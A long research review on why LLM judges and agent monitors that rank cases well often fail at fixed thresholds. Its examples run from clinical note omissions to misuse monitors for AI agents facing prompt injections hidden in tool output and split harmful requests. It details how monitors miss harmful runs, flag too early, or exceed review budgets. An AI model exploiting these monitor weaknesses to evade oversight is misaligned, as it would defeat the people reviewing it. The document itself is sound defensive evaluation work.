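The researchers also used GEPA, an automatic optimiser that rewrites a prompt using examples of its mistakes. Its best rewrite of a prompt for checking individual facts had matched-pair accuracy 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. A rewrite of the best of the eight designs gained 0.4 points on the new consultations, far less than the variation between repeated runs.

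Fox and colleagues conclude that "what is missing is separability, not calibration". By calibration they mean where the threshold is set, not whether the scores are accurate probabilities. The evidence mostly supports them, since no threshold gives useful detection when the AUC is below 0.58. But some changes improved separability a little. Across the eight designs, the AUC rose from 0.503 to 0.575. Explicitly telling a separate judge, which the researchers' company uses in production, to report significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% while false alarms stayed at 12.1%.

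In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a different clinical task. Three language models judged whether chatbot answers to patients' questions left out important information. One dataset had 540 answers with omissions marked by clinicians, and the other had 1,281 answers that GPT-4.1 had graded against clinicians' checklists. AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding one set-up in which the judges used the same checklists as the grader.

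Adding worked examples and more detailed instructions often made the judges flag many more answers. With a five-point scale, Llama 3.3-70B's detection rate on the larger dataset rose from 27% to 68%. Its false alarm rate, calculated from the published precision figures, also rose, from about 9% to 47%, and its AUC barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64. With a three-point scale, the same model's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, although DeLucia and colleagues say that the AUC stayed flat in all cases. Without examples, the model had rated almost every answer complete, so most of its scores were tied.

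With any of these judges, clinicians would have had to review 90 to 92% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

An omission leaves no text for a judge to object to. Fox and colleagues therefore had the judge list the facts that the transcript establishes, then check whether the note contains each one, instead of asking it whether anything is missing.

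They tested several versions of this idea, the most elaborate being a pipeline of separate model calls. One call lists the facts without seeing the note, another removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance, and a third checks whether the note contains each remaining fact (about 38 per note). The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

A second form is a single prompt from an earlier GEPA search, with instructions for the judge to list the facts, check them one by one, and score the note from 0 to 10. The prompt worked poorly until the researchers gave the judge a large reasoning budget. They flagged every note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

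They also tried a simpler method that lists about 62 facts and calculates the share the note covers. Its own rule flagged 98.7% of clean notes, so the table shows its result with a better threshold.

| Method | Pairs, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple recipe, share of facts covered | 0.817 | 20.9% | 10.0% |
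| Pipeline, flag if a critical fact is absent | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt, flag if the score is below 10 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The simple recipe ranks pairs best, but it detects fewer omissions and raises more false alarms than the single prompt. A team that chose among these methods by matched-pair accuracy would pick the wrong one for flagging single notes.

Scores based on the share of facts covered do well on pairs because each flawed note is compared with a twin that has the same other gaps. Across different notes, those gaps drown out the missing fact. In the pipeline's results, clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average and flawed notes 92.9%. On held-out notes, a threshold on this share detected 7.6% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts detected 20.6% at the same false alarm rate, using the same verdicts on individual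 facts. (The pipeline's matched-pair accuracy in the table comes from the share of facts covered, because the rule gives no score.)

The single prompt showed the opposite pattern. It gave more than 90% of clean notes a perfect 10, so a score below 10 was strong evidence of a flaw. Most notes whose omissions it missed also scored 10, which tied them with their clean twins and lowered its accuracy on pairs. The formula for pass/fail verdicts gives ½ + ½ × (0.369 − 0.062), or 0.65, close to the measured 0.67. The coarse scores also leave little choice of threshold, since lowering the cutoff by one point cuts detection to 14.3% and false alarms to 0.9%.

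A further experiment tested whether the pipeline's list of facts was enough on its own. Giving an ordinary judge the list, but still asking for one overall score, raised its matched-pair accuracy on held-out omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. A large reasoning budget also helped the ordinary judge, but with both the budget and the list it reached only 0.699.

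When a fact missing from one part of a note still appeared in another, the pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes and the single prompt flagged only four. The pipeline is also poor at ranking notes with added or altered content (0.661), since an invented statement doesn't reduce the share of facts covered. It costs about $0.45 per note, ten times as much as the single prompt, but it identifies the missing fact when it flags a note.

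These gains warrant caution because Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, designed the pipeline themselves, and chose the flagging rules for both methods after seeing some of the results. They have, however, released their prompts and the judge's verdicts on the test notes. The pipeline also resembles the procedure used to build the test, which could give it an advantage. This resemblance probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the simple recipe ranked pairs about as well with different prompts and a different model listing the facts. Fox, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time.

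Work on real hospital records also supports the approach. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on clinicians' past summaries to predict which sentences in a patient's record belong in a summary, then had a language model check whether an AI-written summary covered them. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries. An average of 5.6 per summary were confirmed by at least one clinician, compared with 3.3 when a language model chose the important sentences. The clinicians didn't judge whether a whole summary deserved a flag, so these figures don't give an operating point.

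### A different model did flag some omissions

The eight designs all used GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Fox and colleagues repeated two of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same prompts. With a single score for support and completeness, matched-pair accuracy on omissions rose from 0.585 to 0.683. The change on single notes was much larger:

| Judge | Threshold | Omissions detected | False alarms |
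|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 or below | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 or below | 19.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | below 10 | 44.9% | 9.6% |

Gemini's result at the stricter threshold was consistent across three runs, with detection between 19.1% and 20.5% and false alarms between 0.9% and 3.6%. At the looser threshold, Gemini with an ordinary prompt detected more omissions than GPT-5.4 had with either list-based method, though with more false alarms. The finding that ordinary judges can't flag omissions in single notes therefore applies to GPT-5.4 at these settings, not to language models in general.

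The difference may come partly from reasoning. Gemini's interface doesn't let users switch reasoning off, so the researchers used its minimum setting. When they gave GPT-5.4 a large reasoning budget with the same prompt, its matched-pair accuracy on held-out omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670. They didn't test whether the added reasoning gave GPT-5.4 a useful threshold for single notes.

Gemini was still much better at detecting false statements than omissions, with matched-pair accuracies of 0.961 and 0.683. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap outside medicine when language models reviewed answer keys containing deliberate mistakes. The models detected 30% of wrongly included answers but only 9% of missing ones, with false alarms on correct keys subtracted.

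### What happened on real notes

To see whether the thresholds would hold in practice, Fox and colleagues applied them, with the same rules as before, to notes from *One note in three* (2026), their own audit of three commercial AI scribes. The audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174.

| Method | Test notes: detected | Test notes: false alarms | Real notes: detected | Real notes: false alarms |
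|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection rose for all three methods, but false alarms rose about eightfold for the pipeline and sevenfold for the single prompt. The gap between the detection and false-alarm rates also widened, so the methods seemed to separate flawed notes from the others better than before, even though the thresholds failed. Part of that improvement probably reflects the number of errors in real notes. The 87 flawed notes had 284 confirmed errors of all kinds, and any of them could have triggered a flag from the single prompt.

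False alarms rose because real notes are less complete than the repaired clean twins. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 per test note. Only 56% of the real notes with no confirmed errors got a perfect 10 from the single prompt, so flagging every note below 10 no longer made sense. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed or left out as too minor.

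With a new threshold of 8, the single prompt detected 32.2% of the flawed real notes with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same notes. At the original threshold, the single prompt's false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribe products, so a threshold that suits one scribe's notes may not suit another's.

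## What does a limited budget for human review require of a monitor's scores?

When Fox and colleagues moved their single prompt from test notes to real ones, its false alarm rate rose from 6% to 44%. How much this matters depends on how a clinic uses its reviewers. If a doctor rereads the 20 most suspicious notes each evening, the clinic doesn't need a threshold. If the clinic instead holds back every flagged note until a doctor checks it, nearly half of its good notes could be delayed.

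### Three rules for spending the budget

An audit budget is the number or share of items that people have the resources to review. Teams can use it in three ways, and each requires something different from the scores.

| Rule | What the scores must get right | Number of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Review the top *k* of a finished batch | Order across the whole pool | Fixed |
| Flag each item that passes a threshold on arrival | Order, and a false alarm rate that holds on new items | Varies with the traffic |
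| Review an item if its expected harm exceeds the cost of review | Calibrated probabilities | Depends on scores and costs |

A top-*k* audit doesn't need calibrated scores. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which selects a fixed number of a language model's answers for review before release, points out that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the selection unchanged. The riskiest 20 answers can score 0.9 or 0.09, as long as all the others score lower. Score offsets that differ between prompts are still a problem, because they change the ranking across the pool.

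A large review budget can't make up for a poor ranking. In *CT0* (2026), a cybersecurity language model chose which quarter of each hour's security alerts an analyst should see. Its selection kept 6.0% of the groups of alerts that belonged to real incidents. A random quarter would have kept about 25%, and a simple rule based on alert counts kept 42.4%.

Fraud researchers often use the top-*k* rule. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, define a day's alerts as the *k* riskiest transactions, where *k* is the most that investigators can check. They call this a simplification because real systems usually raise alerts as transactions come in, without ranking the whole day's transactions.

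A system that flags items on arrival can't determine whether an item will be among the day's top 20. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore measures the threshold for each budget in advance and stores the result with the model. This keeps flags within budget only if new scores resemble the old ones. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security alerts, thresholds fixed in advance to allow ten false alarms a day produced between 8.7 and 11.0 on average, but most of the systems exceeded ten a day in two to four of the seven test environments.

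Even a stable threshold does not adjust to how busy the reviewers are. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where a bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst reviews it in time, the payment goes through. With six analysts, 2% of the alerts from a rule with fixed thresholds expired unreviewed, and the rule stopped 57% of victims' money before payment. With three analysts, 77% of the alerts expired and the rule stopped 24% of the money. A rule that raised its threshold as the queue grew let only 12% of its alerts expire with three analysts and stopped 40% of the money. Total losses under the two rules were still about equal, because the fixed rule held up more of the stolen money later, when thieves tried to move it on. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about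 how long reviews take and how accurate they are.

Under the third rule, the team reviews every run whose probability of harm is above a threshold, however many there are. Suppose a review costs $50 and always prevents the harm, and a harmful agent run that nobody reviews costs $5,000. A review is worthwhile if the probability of harm times $5,000 is more than $50, so the threshold is 1%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that, with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss from a miss. If a monitor overstates every probability fivefold, the team will review runs with a true risk of 0.2%, spending $50 to prevent $10 of expected harm. A top-*k* audit would still select the same runs, because the inflation doesn't change their order.

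The consequences of acting on a flag can also change. *Detection Is Not Enough* applies this kind of calculation to a detector that flags a model's faulty reasoning so that the system can try to repair it. In training, repair fixed 16.1% of the wrong answers it was tried on but spoiled 76.5% of the correct ones, so it raised accuracy only if more than 82.6% of the flagged answers were wrong. On the test data, repairs succeeded less often, and the required share rose to 85.9%.

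Calibration can matter even for a top-*k* audit if some failures are much worse than others. Suppose run A has a 10% chance of causing $10,000 of harm, and run B has a 30% chance of causing $2,000. The expected harm is $1,000 for A and $600 for B, so reviewers should check A first. Squaring the probabilities preserves their order but changes the calculated expected harms to $100 and $180, which would put B first.

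In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) ranked 118,108 card payments first by fraud score and then by score times amount. The top 1% by score contained 18.8% of the money lost to fraud. The top 1% by score times amount contained 38.4%, but the fraudulent share of the flagged money fell from 89% to 33%. Wu doesn't call the second ranking cost-optimal, because the scores weren't calibrated probabilities. Wu adds that a flat cost per review affects how many payments to check but not their order.

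### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs in a month and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. Any monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% will flag 999 of the 99,900 good runs. The weak monitor in the table detects 8% of harmful runs, as did the monitor in the earlier example, which had a matched-pair accuracy of 92% and an AUC of 0.74. The strong monitor detects 80%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful.

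| | Weak monitor | Strong monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| Harmful runs caught | 8 | 80 |
| Harmful runs missed | 92 | 20 |
| Total flags | 1,007 | 1,079 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| Flags per harmful run caught | 126 | 13 |

At ten minutes per flag, reviewers would spend almost as long on the weak monitor's flags (168 hours) as on the strong one's (180 hours). But they would spend 21 hours for each harmful run they found with the weak monitor, and just over two with the strong one.

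Precision depends on the base rate and on the ratio of the two rates:

correct flags / false alarms = (harmful runs / good runs) × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

For the strong monitor, the ratio of correct flags to false alarms is (100/99,900) × (0.80/0.01), or 0.08, which is about one correct flag for every 12 false alarms. For half of all flags to be correct, the detection rate would have to be 999 times the false alarm rate. With 80% detection, the false alarm rate could be no higher than 0.08%.

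A stricter threshold raises precision, but much more for a monitor that already separates the runs well. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about 100 false alarms. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the strong monitor would still catch 53 harmful runs, for a precision of 35%, while the weak one would catch one or two.

Security researchers call this problem the base-rate fallacy, which means judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even if the detector catches all 20, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. At 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2%. Axelsson expected that a security officer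 who saw so many false alarms would start ignoring every alarm, even with enough time to check each one.

Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor, since cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. That holds for detectors that already catch most intrusions, because a detection rate of 70% can't double, while a false alarm rate can fall by a factor of a thousand. A monitor that catches 8% can improve a lot on both.

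One response is to wait for more evidence instead of acting on every signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such waiting-time policies. A second signal can raise precision sharply. If another monitor with the same two rates and independent errors had to confirm the strong monitor's flags, 64 harmful runs and about 10 good ones would remain flagged, for a precision of 86%. Two language models reading the same transcript will probably share many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

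Fraud detection faces similar odds. In PixSim, 0.0056% of payments are fraudulent, and even with the main scoring model, only 6.3% of the alerts on ordinary transfers were correct. A version without statistics on the receiving account had a higher AUC on new data (0.99 against 0.94), yet it flagged or blocked only 43% of victims' money, compared with 88% for the main model. Zeimarani and colleagues explain that removing the statistics mainly changed the order of the very highest scores, where the rules act. AUC averages over millions of legitimate payments, so such changes barely affect it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues object to AUC for a similar reason and prefer to count the frauds found among the alerts that investigators can check.

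### A budget on good runs or on all runs

"A 1% budget" can mean that the monitor may flag 1% of good runs, or that people can review 1% of all runs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses the first meaning, which lets a team set the threshold from scores on good runs alone, without knowing how common misuse is. Research on overseeing possibly untrustworthy models also evaluates monitors under a fixed audit budget.

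When harm is rare, a review budget set as a share of good runs is nearly the same as one set as a share of all runs. The strong monitor, for example, flags 1% of good runs and 1.08% of all runs. The two budgets differ greatly on a benchmark where half the runs are harmful. With 1,000 good and 1,000 harmful runs, a monitor with a 10% false alarm rate and 90% detection flags 1,000 runs. If people could review only 10% of all runs, they would see 200, and even a perfect monitor could catch only 20% of the harmful ones. Detection rates measured under the two kinds of budget are therefore not comparable.

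The difference also matters during an attack. If 5,000 of the 100,000 runs were harmful, the strong monitor would flag 4,000 of them along with 950 good runs. Its false alarm rate would still be 1%, but reviewers would face more than four times as many flags as before. In PixSim's test of a similar surge, fraud rose to five times its usual level while the team and thresholds stayed the same. Each rule stopped only 9 to 16% of victims' money before payment, compared with 32 to 57% in normal conditions.

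### When too many runs share the top score

A monitor can also fail to meet a budget because its scores are too coarse. Suppose a share φ of good runs gets the highest possible score. Any threshold that flags anything flags all of these runs, so the false alarm rate is at least φ. If φ is 25%, the monitor has no usable threshold at a budget of 10%, let alone 1%. Pramod and colleagues found this problem in a monitor that gave about a quarter of good runs the top score, and two others had minimum false alarm rates of 63% and 86% on one type of attack.

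Language-model judges easily produce such ties. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges rated solutions to mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale, while two Qwen judges gave most solutions scores near 10. A high score in that study meant a good solution, but a monitor that gives most runs a high suspicion score has the same problem. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that the number of distinct score levels limits the choice of thresholds, even when the scores rank items well.

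*PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns of failures while an agent is still working, set its thresholds for a false alarm rate of 10%. In 25 of 48 experimental runs it never raised an alert, because so many successful agent runs had reached the highest risk level that alerting at that level would have exceeded the limit. By contrast, a rule in PixSim blocked too much. A deliberately noisy scoring model gave so many payments the maximum score that the cutoff for automatic blocking was also the maximum. The rule blocked every payment with that score, including about 423,000 legitimate ones in 20 days.

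Random tie-breaking can bring the monitor back within its budget. Suppose 25% of good runs and 90% of harmful runs get the top score, and the budget allows a false alarm rate of 1%. The team can flag each top-scoring run with a probability of 1/25, or 4%. This gives

false alarm rate = 0.04 × 25% = 1%

detection rate = 0.04 × 90% = 3.6%

In the example with 100,000 runs, the team would get 999 false alarms and catch three or four harmful runs. Flagging about as many runs at random from the whole pool would catch one. Random tie-breaking does better than this because harmful runs are 3.6 times as likely as good ones to receive the top score, but it can't tell the tied runs apart. Even if the monitor ordered the runs below the top score at random, its AUC would be 0.825, and it would be hard to tell from that figure how badly the monitor performs at this budget.

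In a top-*k* audit, ties at the cutoff cause less trouble, because the team can fill the remaining places at random from the tied items. *Auditing the Judge* does this and averages its results over the random choices. To improve on random selection, a team needs finer scores, such as the mean scores that Wang and colleagues used in *TrustJudge*.

### Many chances to raise a false alarm

So far each run has had one score. Many monitors score an agent after every step and raise an alarm if any score passes the threshold. If each step of a good run has a probability *p* of a false alarm, and the *n* steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

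1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per step becomes 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. In the example with 100,000 runs, a 1% rate per step over ten steps would produce about 9,550 false alarms, compared with 999 if the 1% rate applied to each whole run. Gao argues that the budget should apply to whatever unit a reviewer handles, usually a whole task. If a system retries a task several times, false alarms on every attempt use up the same budget.

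Steps are rarely independent, since a monitor often rereads most of the same transcript each time. Gao shows that, even without independence, the false-alarm rate per task lies between *p* and *n* × *p*. For ten steps at 5%, the rate can be anywhere from 5%, if the same good runs trigger an alarm at every step, to 50%, if no run triggers more than one. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) addresses a similar problem in monitoring over many days, where successive tests are strongly dependent because they reuse much of the same data. It sets its threshold to limit the chance of any false alarm within a moving window, such as 30 days.

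*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two ways to control the overall false-alarm rate when a monitor checks an image generator repeatedly as it produces an image. One is to divide the allowed rate by the number of checks, so an overall rate of 5% over ten steps allows 0.5% per step. This works however the steps are related, but it can be stricter than necessary. The other is to record the highest score that each known good run reaches at any step, then choose a threshold that only 5% of these maximum scores exceed. The maximum scores reflect how strongly the steps depend on each other, so the threshold doesn't have to allow for the worst case.

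Extra steps also inflate the detection rate. Suppose the monitor has a 50% chance of flagging the one harmful step in a run and a 5% chance of flagging each of nine harmless steps. If these chances are independent, it will flag the harmful step in 50% of harmful runs and only harmless steps in another 18%, for a detection rate of 68%. In that 18%, a reviewer who looks only at the flagged steps may find nothing wrong and dismiss the alarm.

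Longer runs get more false alarms too. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a good run with five steps has a 5% chance of being flagged, and one with fifty steps has a 39% chance. Run length then acts like the item effects described earlier, so a test on matched pairs of equal length won't reveal that the monitor will mostly flag long runs.

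## How well do agent monitors with high ranking scores perform at a fixed threshold?

A monitor with an AUC above 0.9 can catch almost all harmful cases or none of them at a fixed threshold. Pramod and colleagues tested one with an AUC of 0.985 that caught 99.7% of harmful runs while flagging at most 10% of good ones. Gao tested one with an AUC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

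### Thresholds locked before the test

Gao's monitors read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They add little computation because the model produces these numbers anyway. Gao tested them in four settings.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | When it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a message concerns a high-stakes situation | On reading the message |
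| LASR | Whether a small Llama model will refuse a request | Before the model writes anything |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will follow an instruction that an attacker hid in a tool's output | Before the agent's next step |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | Before each action |

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used only the visible text, one that used only activations, and one that used both. Gao chose thresholds on separate calibration data to limit the false alarm rate to 5% or 10%, then applied them unchanged to the test data. The thresholds included a safety margin to give 95% confidence that the true false alarm rate would stay within the limit if calibration and test data came from the same distribution.

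| Setting and monitor | AUC | 5% budget: detected | 5% budget: false alarms | 10% budget: detected | 10% budget: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| Models Under Pressure, combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR, text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| LASR, combined | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
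| AgentDojo, last-token activations | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |

On Models Under Pressure, adding activations raised detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%, but AUC barely reflected this improvement, rising by less than 0.02.

The combined monitor's 64% detection rate is also better than it looks, because its threshold produced only 0.7% false alarms. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor with the same AUC would detect about 48% at a 0.7% false alarm rate and 78% at the full 5%. The threshold was so strict because Gao had only 69 good calibration examples for this setting. On LASR, which had 372, the margin reduced detection much less. Removing it raised the activation monitor's detection at the 5% budget only from 71.9% to 74.8%.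 Most of the refusals that monitor missed had scores that overlapped with those of requests the model went on to answer.

Of LASR's 969 test requests, 207 also appear in its training data. On the 762 that Gao could treat as new, the combined monitor had an AUC of 0.943 and detected 70.7% at the 5% budget, so the overlap doesn't explain its performance.

### Why the AgentDojo monitor caught nothing

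The AgentDojo agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as detected if any of its harmful attempts crossed the threshold, and as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts did. Thirty-eight cases had at least one harmful attempt, 75 had at least one safe attempt, and 31 had both.

The AUC of 0.922 is calculated over individual attempts, whereas the detection rate of zero is calculated over whole cases. False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, so keeping the per-case false alarm rate within 5% requires a threshold above the highest-scoring safe attempt in nearly every case. No harmful attempt scored that high. When Gao later repeated the analysis with only the first attempt at each case, the text monitor detected 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 when all ten attempts counted. A team that never retries a task therefore can't use the ten-attempt figures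 to estimate its own detection rate.

At the 10% budget, the problem was instead too many false alarms. The monitor using last-token activations raised them in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The test cases evidently differed in some way that raised the scores of safe attempts.

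The alarms also came mostly from tasks that used the messaging tool Slack. At the 5% budget, these tasks accounted for every correct detection by the three main monitors and both of the text monitor's false alarms. The text monitor's false alarm rate was therefore 14.3% on Slack cases, compared with 2.7% overall.

The samples are small, so detecting 0 of 38 harmful cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, and 14 false alarms out of 75 with a true false alarm rate of 11% to 29%. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 harmful cases, and therefore labels the AgentDojo result as insufficiently supported. On ST-WebAgentBench, the calibration data contained only 23 independent good examples, too few to set a threshold with the required confidence even at the 10% budget. In that case Gao's procedure sets no threshold and the monitor never raises an alarm,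 which Gao doesn't count as a false alarm rate of zero.

### A lower AUC with better detection

Gao also trained a LASR monitor to maximise partial AUC over false alarm rates from 0 to 10%. Its full AUC was 0.918, compared with 0.934 for the ordinary activation monitor. But at the 10% false alarm budget, it had a higher detection rate (81.1% versus 77.8%) and a lower false alarm rate (6.7% versus 8.7%). The training improved the ranking at strict thresholds and worsened it at loose ones that the team would never use.

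This example shows what can happen, but it isn't evidence that the training method works. Gao tried the method after seeing the test results, and a version aimed at the 5% budget lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

### Three levels of claim

Gao sets out what researchers need to demonstrate before they make each of three claims about a monitor.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the behaviour | Good ranking on new data |
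| The activations improve on a text monitor | A reliable gain over a capable monitor that sees the same text at the same moment |
| The monitor works as an alarm | A threshold fixed in advance, false alarms within budget on new data, enough harmful cases, and adequate detection |

An AUC on new data can show only that the activations contain information. Results on AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench support only that claim, because activations didn't reliably improve on the text monitor in either. Results on Models Under Pressure and LASR also support the claim that activations improve on the text monitor. No setting supports the claim that the monitor works as an alarm. Even a monitor that did work as an alarm might not help, because the reviews or blocks it triggers could do more harm than good. Gao treats whether it helps as a separate question.

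"Adequate detection" meant at least 80% at both budgets. Gao calls this bar a project rule, not a universal standard, and a team with no other protection might accept a monitor that catches 72% with 2.4% false alarms. Gao also states that the paper does "*not* argue that activation monitors universally fail". The four settings aren't a random sample of uses, and the tests on both AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench used a single layer of one model with 7 billion parameters.

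### Judging the agent's action or the conversation

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors that read text, not activations. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and covers two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In the other, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool's output. The table gives results for four of the 17 monitor configurations they evaluated. All four run on the same 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, and detection is measured at a false alarm rate of at most 10%.

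| What the monitor judges | Split requests: AUC | Split requests: detected | Hidden instructions: AUC | Hidden instructions: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | – |
| Current action, with full history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Passages extracted from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 | 99.5% |
| Current action alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |

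The content monitor was the best of these at detecting split requests, but it was close to chance on hidden instructions, where none of its thresholds met the budget. This is probably because the good runs in the hidden-instruction tests are those in which the agent received the malicious instruction and ignored it. Good and harmful runs contain the same alarming text, so a monitor has to use what the agent did to tell them apart. The content monitor would look much better on an ordinary stream, where most good runs contain no malicious text.

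These detection rates are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold on the same good runs they used to measure false alarms. The rates are still much higher than Gao's, though the budgets are only partly comparable. A 10% false alarm rate would produce 9,990 false alarms in the earlier example of 100,000 runs.

### Flags at the wrong time

A flag is most useful if it comes before the harm is complete. Pramod and colleagues therefore checked whether the monitor's first flag in each harmful run fell within the window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that achieves the attacker's goal. The monitor that judged the current action with full history flagged 94.9% of harmful runs within this window for hidden instructions, but only 43.3% for split requests. The best configuration for split requests reached 49.5%, and the content monitor reached 16.6%. These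 rates for split requests would fall by about 12 percentage points on average if the thresholds were fixed on separate data.

Almost all the badly timed flags were too early. Many fell on preparatory steps that weren't yet harmful, and allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the rates by 14 to 27 points. An early flag still prevents the harm if the system then blocks the run. But a reviewer who reads the transcript only up to the flag may find nothing that justifies a block and let the run continue.

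The windows are uncertain. A language model marked where the harm began in the split-request runs. A model from another company independently marked 40 of those runs, and the two models chose the same message in 27.

The researchers also built twins of the harmful runs, identical to the originals up to a chosen point, where the agent refuses to continue. When the agent refused at its first opportunity to do harm, the monitors that judged actions separated harmful runs from their twins fairly well, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.91 across ten models. But at thresholds set for 10% false alarms on ordinary good runs, most of them flagged 28 to 48% of the twins. A threshold set on ordinary runs can therefore produce three to five times the intended rate of false alarms when a user asks for something harmful and the agent declines.

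### Longer reviews and more rejections

How much a monitor reads at once also affects where it falls on its curve, and sometimes the curve itself. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied monitors that approve or reject an agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. They took correct plans and replaced one action in each with an error that the software would accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. The monitor saw the last one, two, three, five or eight actions of a plan, ending with the altered action. It judged the flawed plan and its correct version separately.

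These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on shopping tasks. The last column is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 0 for a monitor that can't tell the two kinds of plan apart and 1 for a perfect one.

| Actions reviewed together | Errors detected | Correct plans rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.35 |
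| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.04 |

All six monitors did best when they reviewed one or two actions at a time, both on the shopping tasks and on a second set of tasks that used several apps. Claude Opus 4.8 detected 98.5% of errors in single shopping actions and rejected 3.2% of correct ones. With eight actions, it rejected every plan, including the correct ones. A team that measured only detection would choose to review eight actions at a time, even though the monitor then rejects nearly everything.

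The shopping tests had only 31 correct plans, so their false alarm rates are rough. The app tests had 200, and Llama's difference also fell in them, from 0.50 with one action to 0.19 with eight. In practice, a monitor would mostly review plans written by an agent. Correct agent-written plans were rejected about a third as often as the benchmark's own correct plans, but they were also rejected more often as the reviews grew longer.

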